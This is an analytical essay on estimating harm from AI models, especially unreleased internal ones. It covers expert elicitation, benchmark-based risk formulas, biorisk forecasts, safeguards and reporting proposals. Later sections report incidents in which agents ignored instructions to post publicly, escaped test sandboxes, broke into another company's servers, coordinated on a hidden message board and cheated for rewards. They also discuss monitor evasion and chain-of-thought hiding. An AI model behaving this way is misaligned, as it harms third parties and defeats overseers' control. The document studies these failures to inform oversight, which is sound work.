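Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. Each $p_i$ is the chance of succeeding at one step, given success at the step before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. SaferAI includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. If an attacker can try two independent routes, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so two routes that each have a 20% chance give a 36% chance overall.

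The next step is to set a baseline, the value of every factor in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. SaferAI takes it from crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews each risk model. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he challenged all three. That is reassuring, but the test involved only one person, and attackers publish so little about their failures that even an attentive reviewer has little evidence for checking a success rate.

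SaferAI connects a particular AI model to the formula through key risk indicators, which are measurements of the model's behaviour that give indirect evidence about a factor. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so SaferAI uses benchmarks. It wanted benchmarks that the best models were still far from completing, that researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled real attacks and could be ranked by difficulty. From 24 candidates, it chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards.

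Experts then estimate how each factor changes with the benchmark result. SaferAI picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty and asks, for each one, what the factor's value would be if attackers had full access to a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again. The analyst can interpolate between the answers to get a curve from benchmark performance to the factor's value. If the experts' best guess for the chance of getting into a network is 25% at the second task and 31% at the third, the estimate for a model halfway between the two is 28%.

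This curve is useful for unreleased models because the experts give estimates for capabilities that no model has yet. An analyst who later learns or guesses an internal model's score can read the factors directly off the curve. But developers usually publish a percentage rather than a list of solved tasks, and models don't fail in strict order of difficulty, so the analyst has to approximate which task counts as the hardest one solved.

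The last step is a simulation that picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage. Drawing all the factors from the same expert matters because an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Averaging each factor across the experts beforehand would hide that link.

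### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a risk model for ransomware attacks on small firms has three steps. All the figures in the table are invented. The last column shows total yearly damage as one input moves from its lowest to its highest plausible value while the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range | Yearly damage over that range |
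|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 200–1,000 | $324m–$1,620m |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 60 | 50–80 | $405m–$648m |
| Getting in | 20% | 30% | 20–40% | $324m–$648m |
| Spreading through the network | 40% | 50% | 40–60% | $389m–$583m |
| Encrypting the files | 50% | 60% | 50–70% | $405m–$567m |
| Damage per success | $250,000 | $300,000 | $200,000–$600,000 | $324m–$972m |

Without AI, 10,000 attempts a year with a 4% chance of success produce 400 successful attacks and $100 million in damage. With AI, the best guesses are 18,000 attempts, a 9% chance of success and $486 million in damage. Attempts would rise by 80%, the chance of success would more than double, and damage per successful attack would rise by 20%, which together would multiply total damage almost fivefold.

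The best guesses understate the expected damage, because some of the ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. SaferAI fits unbounded quantities, such as the number of attackers, with a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *a* and *b* are the ends of the distribution and *m* is the most likely value. Treating the plausible range in the table as those ends, the mean number of attackers is 400, not 300. Using the means of all six inputs raises the expected damage to $740 million. If the inputs vary independently, about nine in ten simulated totals would fall between $340 million and $1.4 billion.

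The number of attackers accounts for roughly 57% of the variance in the estimated total damage, damage per success for another 25%, and the three success probabilities together for about 14%. Raising only the highest plausible number of attackers, from 1,000 to 2,800, would increase the expected damage to $1.3 billion, even if every best guess stayed the same. The benchmarks measure technical skill, which bears most directly on the success probabilities. They are less informative about how many people would take up ransomware if it became easier, which depends mainly on criminals' behavior.

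The formula gives expected damage, and for a common crime that is the useful figure, since at least one success a year is certain. For a rare catastrophe the analyst wants a probability. If the expected number of successful attacks in a year is λ, and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

which is 2% when λ is 0.02.

### What the cyber models found

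In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than with no AI. The best AI was defined as one that solved 55% of Cybench, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5% of BountyBench, as an OpenAI coding agent did. Expected damage increased most for amateur phishing. It rose substantially further with a hypothetical model that could solve everything on both benchmarks. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of the change.

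In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by top-level states, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a judgement that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical artifact. The estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the mean even where the best guess hardly moved. The second explanation is plausible, since the invented example shows how strongly the upper end of a range can affect the total.

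Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated those narrow ranges. Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the rest, SaferAI had the model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' success probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%.

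Differences of that size compound, so if all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be 37 times too low. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts, in places by more than a factor of ten. So eight of the nine results come from a method that gave a far lower answer than people did in the one case where the two could be compared. SaferAI recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, and offers them as a starting point for criticism.

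The human answers have weaknesses too. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so experts with unusual estimates did not reliably give wider ranges. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. An outsider applying the map to an internal model will therefore be relying on the part the experts agreed on least.

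More experts might reduce the sampling error, but they couldn't supply the missing evidence, because no one has measured how a given Cybench result changes the number of ransomware gangs. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which reports an earlier SaferAI study, defends relying on experts as a temporary necessity, in the hope that tests and trials will gradually replace some of their judgement. American nuclear regulators also use expert estimates when they assess power plants.

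SaferAI assumes attackers can use everything a model can do, as if it had no safeguards, so its estimates are too high for a well-guarded product. For an internal model, the estimates describe what would happen if attackers obtained it, but they are little help in estimating the risk in the year before that. SaferAI also covers only nine types of attack and no entirely new ones, so even an accurate total would leave out part of the risk.

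### Asking for the probability directly

There are almost no crime statistics from which to estimate a baseline for a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic. For these events, forecasters have mostly used conditional questions, estimating how likely the event is and how likely it would be if AI had a particular capability.

The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

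The participants considered thirteen possible AI capabilities. For one, they were asked to suppose that in early 2026 an AI model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI reached that level. Several other capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

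Safeguards changed the forecasts nearly as much as capability did. The experts' median forecast was a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of their best models private and protected those models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these medians, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The experts judged all these measures together, so the result doesn't show how much closed weights alone would reduce the risk.

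The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts' forecast had become 1.5%. The arithmetic gives some support. For any one forecaster, the overall risk is an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the capability is. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can't consider the capability more than 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% already makes 0.3%. Such a person should raise the overall figure a great deal on learning that the capability has arrived. (The medians may come from different people, so this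 is a rough check.)

A later survey casts doubt on that conclusion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports forecasts by 77 people, again a mix of biology experts and strong generalists, made after o3 had passed the virology threshold. The event they forecast was slightly broader than before, because an outbreak causing $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the original overall figure and a fifth of the conditional one.

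One possible reason is that these were mostly or entirely different people, some of whom may not have known about the virology result. Forecasters may also take a test less seriously once a model has passed it and nothing terrible has happened. A conditional forecast also reflects what the condition implies about other things. Hearing that AI matched top virologists by early 2026 would have suggested to the original experts that AI progress in general was much faster than they thought, which may explain some of the rise to 1.5%. Whichever explanation is right, an outsider shouldn't put 1.5% into a risk estimate just because a new model does well on the virology test.

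A median also does not show how much the forecasters disagree. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of participants gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after they saw one another's forecasts and the result of a randomised trial of AI assistance in the laboratory. This narrowing may come partly from learning and partly from people moving towards the group.

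Some analysts combine the two approaches. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model built from historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Righetti considers an AI system that raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that also produces significant results in a test of planning an attack. In the model, this system raises the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. Outside reviewers gave similar median ranges. The sixfold increase resembles the fivefold one in the biorisk study, although the two cover different events. Righetti thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run a survey, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

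### Whether dividing the question helps

Critics of SaferAI's approach doubt that its detailed risk model gives better estimates than asking experts directly. One objection is that benchmark scores carry little information about the potential impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview. The critics argue that experts would give better estimates if they had a full description of what the model could do than if they knew only which benchmark tasks it had solved. This objection has some merit because there is no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code.

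The other objection is that the formula treats the factors as separate, when attackers and defenders react to each other. If an attack becomes more profitable, more people will attempt it, and as losses mount, firms will spend more on defence. An expert who gives a single estimate of total damage can allow for these reactions, as well as for a government crackdown or a new type of attack.

The invented example shows how much such reactions could matter. In it, the AI model raises the expected loss per attempt 2.7-fold. If the number of attackers rose in the same proportion, there would be 540 instead of 300, and the best-guess damage would be $875 million. If firms improved their security enough to return the chance of getting in to its old 20%, the damage would be $324 million. SaferAI asks its experts to consider whether AI will attract new attackers, but its formula doesn't ensure that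 their answer is consistent with their estimates of success and damage. It (SaferAI) holds defences fixed, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders.

SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer, as experts told its researchers. Some older studies of probability judgement also found that people estimate better when they divide a question into parts. People who answer one broad question may be imagining different attacks, in which case their disagreement reveals little about the risk. Unlike a single figure for total damage, a detailed model can attribute the increase to particular steps, which helps a defender decide where to spend money.

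Critics reply that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how the parts combine. A model that uses only their narrow answers replaces that disagreement with the modeller's own view of how the parts combine, and its output looks more certain than the experts are.

SaferAI acknowledges much of this. It says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its current risk models, and reports that some experts thought the tasks were irrelevant to the attack steps they had to estimate. It plans to add richer indicators, including cyber ranges (simulated networks that an AI model tries to break into), analysis of transcripts of AI models at work, and records of real incidents. It also wants to ask experts to estimate the total directly and use their answers to find where the detailed risk model is unrealistic, but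 it does not yet have the money and expert time.

Until someone compares the two methods on outcomes, neither deserves much confidence for estimating AI risk. The critics are more convincing about crucial omissions, because an error in one success probability changes the total by a modest factor, while leaving out how defenders react can change it by much more. But their case for direct questions is strongest when experts have detailed information about the model. Outsiders judging an internal model may have only two scores and a paragraph of description, and experts given only that will be guessing with either method. Asking both ways takes more work, but a large gap between the answers would at least be a warning that one of them leaves something out.

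### When a model reaches the top of the benchmark

SaferAI's map ends at a model that reliably solves even the hardest tasks on Cybench and BountyBench. Any stronger model gets the same estimate, because the experts answered no questions about stronger models. The ECI formula also gives no finite capability for a score of 100%. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require, but not how much more capable it is.

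If harm rises with capability, the risk figure at the top of the map is a minimum for every model that reaches it. Suppose an outsider gives a 60% chance that an internal model is just at the top, where the yearly risk is 2%, and a 40% chance that it is well beyond, where the true risk is 8%. The map assigns 2% to both cases, but the probability-weighted average is 4.4%. The error is largest for the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be internal.

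Even treating the figure as a minimum requires some care. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but the simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve a harder task. In those scenarios, the hardest task may not have the highest risk estimate.

Saturation can also distort an estimate before both benchmarks reach 100%, because each factor in SaferAI's models depends on only one of them. In the ransomware example, suppose five of the six factors depend on Cybench and only the chance of getting in depends on BountyBench. A new model that raised every factor by 20% would roughly triple the damage. But if older models had already completed Cybench, the map would reflect only the change in BountyBench and show a 20% increase, with no sign of the error in the output. This is a realistic worry because models were much closer to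 completing Cybench than BountyBench when SaferAI built the map, and the experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench.

Extending the curve past its last point is the easiest remedy and perhaps the least trustworthy. In the scenario of sabotage at large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts consistently judged that AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to complete the benchmark probably could. If harm depends on passing bottlenecks like that one, it may stay almost flat and then jump, and a line drawn through the earlier points won't predict the jump.

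A harder benchmark can distinguish between models that score near the top of the old one, but experts' earlier estimates don't transfer to it. They have to estimate every factor again for the new tasks, and according to Murray and colleagues a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare combination of skills. Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, an organisation with many scenarios could spend much of its time redoing these estimates. Questions based on a measure with no upper limit, such as the time horizon, would stay useful for longer. For example, an expert could estimate how many ransomware attacks there would be if models could complete tasks that take people a day, a week or a month. Testers would still need tasks long enough to measure such models.

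Direct forecasts have a similar problem. The biorisk experts gave one figure for AI that matches the best team of virologists, which doesn't distinguish a model that barely matches the team from one that far surpasses it. The experts were also asked about AI that enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. These thresholds are better at distinguishing between highly capable models and are closer to the harm itself. But testing whether a model meets them takes a laboratory, novices and several weeks, by which time the developer may be using a newer model.

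## Behaviour, safeguards and use: what capability scores leave out

Two models with the same ECI can carry very different risks. Capability limits the harm a model could do, but the harm it actually does also depends on how often it attempts something harmful, how many of those attempts its safeguards stop, and how much people use it. For harm that a model causes by its own actions, the expected number of incidents in a year is roughly

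$$\lambda = n \times q \times (1-s)$$

where *n* is the number of runs, *q* is the model's propensity (the share of runs in which it attempts the harmful act) and *s* is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. The formula assumes that every attempt the safeguards miss succeeds. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a company sells one version of a model and uses an equally capable version internally.

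| | Public version | Internal version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Runs with a harmful attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts the safeguards stop | 99% | 80% |
| Expected incidents a year | 1 | 20 |

The internal version does a tenth of the work but causes 20 times as many incidents. Its permissions would also affect how much damage each incident does.

### Whether harmful behaviour rises with capability

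Testers measure a released model's propensity for harmful behaviour by staging situations where such behaviour would help it reach a goal, then counting how often it occurs. For an internal model, outsiders have only what the developer reports, which may be very little. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report, states that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, but it covers only one propensity test, on honesty.

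Equally capable models can behave very differently. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out each step almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity to do harm. Both refused at high rates when the researchers questioned them afterwards, so an auditor who relied on those refusals would have missed the difference.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motives, dangerous capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied each model's three scores into one risk score. They also ran every model through 400 simulated cases (20 versions of each of 20 scenarios) and counted a case as a failure if the model completed the harmful objective without a monitoring model noticing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini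 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in evasion.

Across the 13 models, the risk score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. At the level of individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation. Part of the correlation comes from the scoring method, which counts a model as safe if it is too weak to finish the harmful task. The scenarios were also designed to provoke failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often the models misbehave in ordinary work.

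*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers 18 models and finds that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion gradually declined among newer models. A hacking test mostly measures whether a model can break in, so a more capable model gets a worse safety score even if it is no more inclined to hack. Lower hacking scores therefore don't by themselves show that models behave worse as they improve. On deception and self-replication, most models stayed in the lowest risk zone, and only certain reasoning models reached the early-warning zone.

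The update in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. Among 13 newer models, success on Cybench's hacking puzzles correlated strongly with general reasoning ability, but dishonesty depended on something else. Training models on data in which only 1–5% of the examples were bad made them dishonest in unrelated areas too. A small fault in an internal model's training data could therefore change its behaviour without affecting its benchmark scores.

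Studies that measure behaviour more directly find no consistent relation with capability. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had 12 models run competing simulated businesses and ranked their capability by the profits they made when working alone. The correlation between this rank and a model's rate of misaligned messages was −0.07. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relation in either direction could still exist.

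A larger model can be safer than a smaller one in one family and less safe in another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In 12.5% of cases, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model behaved safely and the larger one didn't. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models, the larger one behaved safely in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%.

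The test matters at least as much as the model. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misalignment rates from 22% to 98% across ten model variants, and model families that leaned one way in one scenario leaned the opposite way in another. A developer that published results from only one scenario could make its model look better or worse than a competitor's.

The kind of misbehaviour may also change. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies from one attempt to the next. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors varied. Larger models were more erratic in several settings, though the effect of size depended on the experiment. The researchers expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a harmful goal. An erratic model with access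 to important systems can still do serious damage.

An outsider should therefore assume a wide range for an internal model's propensity to misbehave, even if its capability is well known. If the model is equally likely to misbehave at a tenth of the public model's rate, the same rate or ten times the rate, its expected rate is 3.7 times the public model's. The true average could be even higher if companies tend to withhold their worst-behaved models.

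### Safeguards

Outsiders can test many of the safeguards on a public product. They can see which requests it refuses, try to get around the refusals, and report what gets through. They can't see the monitoring that runs behind the product, but developers often describe it, and a widespread failure is hard to hide.

Some internal tests use helpful-only versions instead. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in a virology trial, according to Delaney and colleagues, who cite the model's April 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model). The card also describes a 24-hour review before staff began using the model. The review included checks for whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

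Companies also monitor internal agents by reading their chains of thought. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and training a model on how acceptable its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the Mythos Preview incident had changed that model's reasoning. Outsiders could hardly have detected this from the models' capability scores.

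Huang and colleagues measured how much safeguards can change the risk of a single model. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of their 400 cases. Extra training aimed at its worst tendencies reduced this to 25%, and also telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 22%. Better monitoring without the extra training reduced failures only to 30%. The model's average on five general benchmarks barely changed with the training, from 86.2 to 85.7. An outsider looking only at the benchmarks would have treated the two versions as the same model, although the retrained one, with better monitoring, failed about a third less often.

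### Permissions, copies and internet access

The public can see which tools a product offers, including whether it can search the web. Customers decide what else to connect it to, so no one has a complete picture of its use, but many customers publicly describe what they do with it. Inside a company, a few teams decide what a model may do, and outsiders learn what those teams decided only if the company tells them.

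Some disclosures give a rough idea of the scale of internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. If the number of runs grew by the same factor, the expected number of incidents would too, unless the model behaved better or OpenAI improved its safeguards. The figure doesn't show whether people review the code before it is used, which may matter more.

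Running many copies of a model makes rare behaviour likely. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a restriction, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent copies will find one. Copies that can communicate are more dangerous, because one that succeeds can help all the others.

Internet access determines whether a misbehaving agent can reach anyone outside the company, so developers run many internal tests without it. An outsider can't check that a test is disconnected, and two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed that the developer can be wrong about it too.

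### The unreleased model that posted to GitHub

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the same model had ignored restrictions during limited internal use.

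In one case, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

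OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The monitor looks at the whole session because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result no one would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It didn't publish a catch rate, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

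Before the disclosure, outsiders knew that OpenAI had a model with unusual persistence and mathematical ability, but not that it had misbehaved. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub post at least ten weeks after the model made it, so the post came before the mathematical announcement. The post was public, and at least six later record entries in the contest cite it, but its readers could hardly have known that OpenAI had told the model to post elsewhere. The most useful warning would have been a measure of how often the model kept trying after a restriction blocked it, on tasks as long as its real ones, compared with earlier models.

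OpenAI said on 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to this model several weeks earlier. By that date, a different internal model had broken into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks, when agents left their isolated test environments and looked for answers elsewhere. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

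The agents came from two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, both with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The internal model was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who had learned its size would have had no reason to consider it much more dangerous than the public model.

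The two models' behaviour may have differed because of their training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch and communicated with one another without permission. Some received rewards after cheating this way, which would have reinforced the behaviour. These rising rates would have been the best warning, but OpenAI found them only after the break-in, using monitors it had improved once it knew what to look for.

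The tests also made misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents most responsible for the break-in also used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. Many kept going after finding the answers because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them.

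*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in about 1,200 separate test environments used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, so an estimate based on one agent's ability would have been too low.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date | What happened |
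|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
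| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the break-in publicly |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents, then says so publicly |

OpenAI disclosed none of its early warnings before the break-in, so outsiders had only general reasons for concern, such as METR's finding in May that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. A count of unauthorised actions during internal tests would have been far more specific. But a company can have the right evidence without understanding it, as when the people who handled the 5 July incident didn't know what their colleagues had seen in late May.

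Safeguards probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the same models would have been much less likely to get as far in a public product. But OpenAI made this judgement about its own safeguards after the incident, and detecting an attack doesn't guarantee stopping it in time.

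The outside investigation was too limited to settle these questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report that Greenblatt summarises, is the work of three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The early warnings and most of the training history fall outside those dates, so what is known about them comes from OpenAI's account.

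### What developers could report

The law may not require a developer to report an incident like this. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the break-in seemingly wouldn't be reportable under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or a similar Illinois law, SB 315. From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of whether companies follow their safety plans, but the audits won't have to assess whether those plans are adequate.

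In April 2026, before these incidents, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a standard set of indicators for internal models. They sort the indicators by whether the danger comes from the model or from an employee, and by whether the evidence concerns means, motive or opportunity.

| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Capability scores; contribution to real AI research; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored; cheating on tasks; log of observed misbehaviour | Uses and permissions; quality of monitoring; results of attempts to defeat the controls |
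| An employee or contractor | Uplift compared with public models; scores on biological, chemical and cyber tests; resistance to jailbreaks | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged | Number of people at each level of access; logging; measures against theft and coercion |

Several of these indicators would supply inputs to the formula for expected incidents. Developers would report what fraction of known bad behaviour their monitors catch and how often the monitors raise false alarms, which would help estimate *s*. The log of misbehaviour would help estimate *q* because it has a deliberately low threshold and includes harmless incidents. Developers would also report how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards, and how much AI-written code goes into use without human review.

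A developer would have to report on an internal model if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that makes its behaviour harder to predict. The developer would have to update the report every three months, or within 14 days if a serious, unforeseen incident or a change in the model undermined the argument that it is safe. Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments based on a model's lack of ability to fail first as models improve. Arguments about a model's motives would eventually matter most, although motives are the hardest to measure.

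The timetable might have been too slow in July. If OpenAI had treated the incident of 5 July as the trigger, its report would have been due on 19 July, a week after agents broke into Hugging Face. Counting the unauthorised internet access of 26 May would have moved the deadline to 9 June, more than a month before the break-in. The rule would have helped only if someone had recognised that earlier event as serious. Because the rule applies to models in internal use, a developer might also argue that it doesn't cover a model still in training or testing.

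The public might not see the most useful numbers. Delaney and colleagues want the evidence about employees to go to regulators confidentially, since it could help a thief, and would let companies redact the public summary of the rest. But they also want an explanation for any indicator the companies leave out, which would at least let outsiders tell whether a test was not run or its result was withheld.

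For serious incidents, METR wants independent investigators to find out which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A narrower early inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

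## When a relation measured on released models holds for unreleased ones

Most of the evidence linking proxies to harm comes from released models, because outsiders can test those. An outsider who applies this evidence to an unreleased model assumes that two models with the same proxy values carry the same risk, even if the public can use only one of them. This is the transfer assumption, and every estimate for an unreleased model depends on some version of it.

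### The transfer assumption

Let *X* stand for the proxies an outsider has measured, such as training compute and benchmark scores, and *H* for a stated harm. Let *R* be 1 if the public can use the model and 0 if it can't. The transfer assumption is that, for every set of proxy values *x*,

$$P(H \mid X=x,\, R=0) = P(H \mid X=x,\, R=1)$$

Applying a relation measured on released models to unreleased ones assumes that, once an outsider knows a model's proxies, learning whether the developer released it would not change the estimated risk. Unreleased models can still be riskier on average, for example because they are more capable, as long as a released model with the same proxies would be just as risky.

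The assumption that a relation measured on released models holds for unreleased ones is more plausible for some harms than for others. It is false for misuse by the general public, who have no access to unreleased models. Internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The assumption is more likely to hold for a narrower quantity, such as how often a model tries to get around a restriction on a fixed set of tasks with fixed safeguards. An outsider then has to account separately for differences in safeguards and use.

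The equation is also useless for any *x* that no released model has, because the right-hand side then has no data behind it. An outsider therefore needs overlap as well:

$$P(R=1 \mid X=x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ an unreleased model might have}$$

In practice, the two formulas come down to four conditions, and each can fail.

A proxy has to measure the same thing in released and unreleased models. A time horizon, for example, depends heavily on how many tokens the model may use per task. If a developer gave its internal model a larger token budget than testers gave the released models, an internal model with the same time horizon as a released one would be less capable, and an outsider would overestimate its ability.

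A relation measured on released models holds for unreleased ones only if the two groups overlap in capability. The unreleased model on OpenAI's log-perplexity chart is ahead of every named model, so estimating its risk from that chart means extending a curve beyond the data.

A relation measured on released models holds for unreleased ones only if no unmeasured factor affects both release and risk. For example, the persistence of the internal OpenAI model that posted to GitHub made it riskier and led OpenAI to pause access, but outsiders had no measurement of that persistence. If developers hold models back for such reasons, released models will be better behaved than unreleased ones with the same scores.

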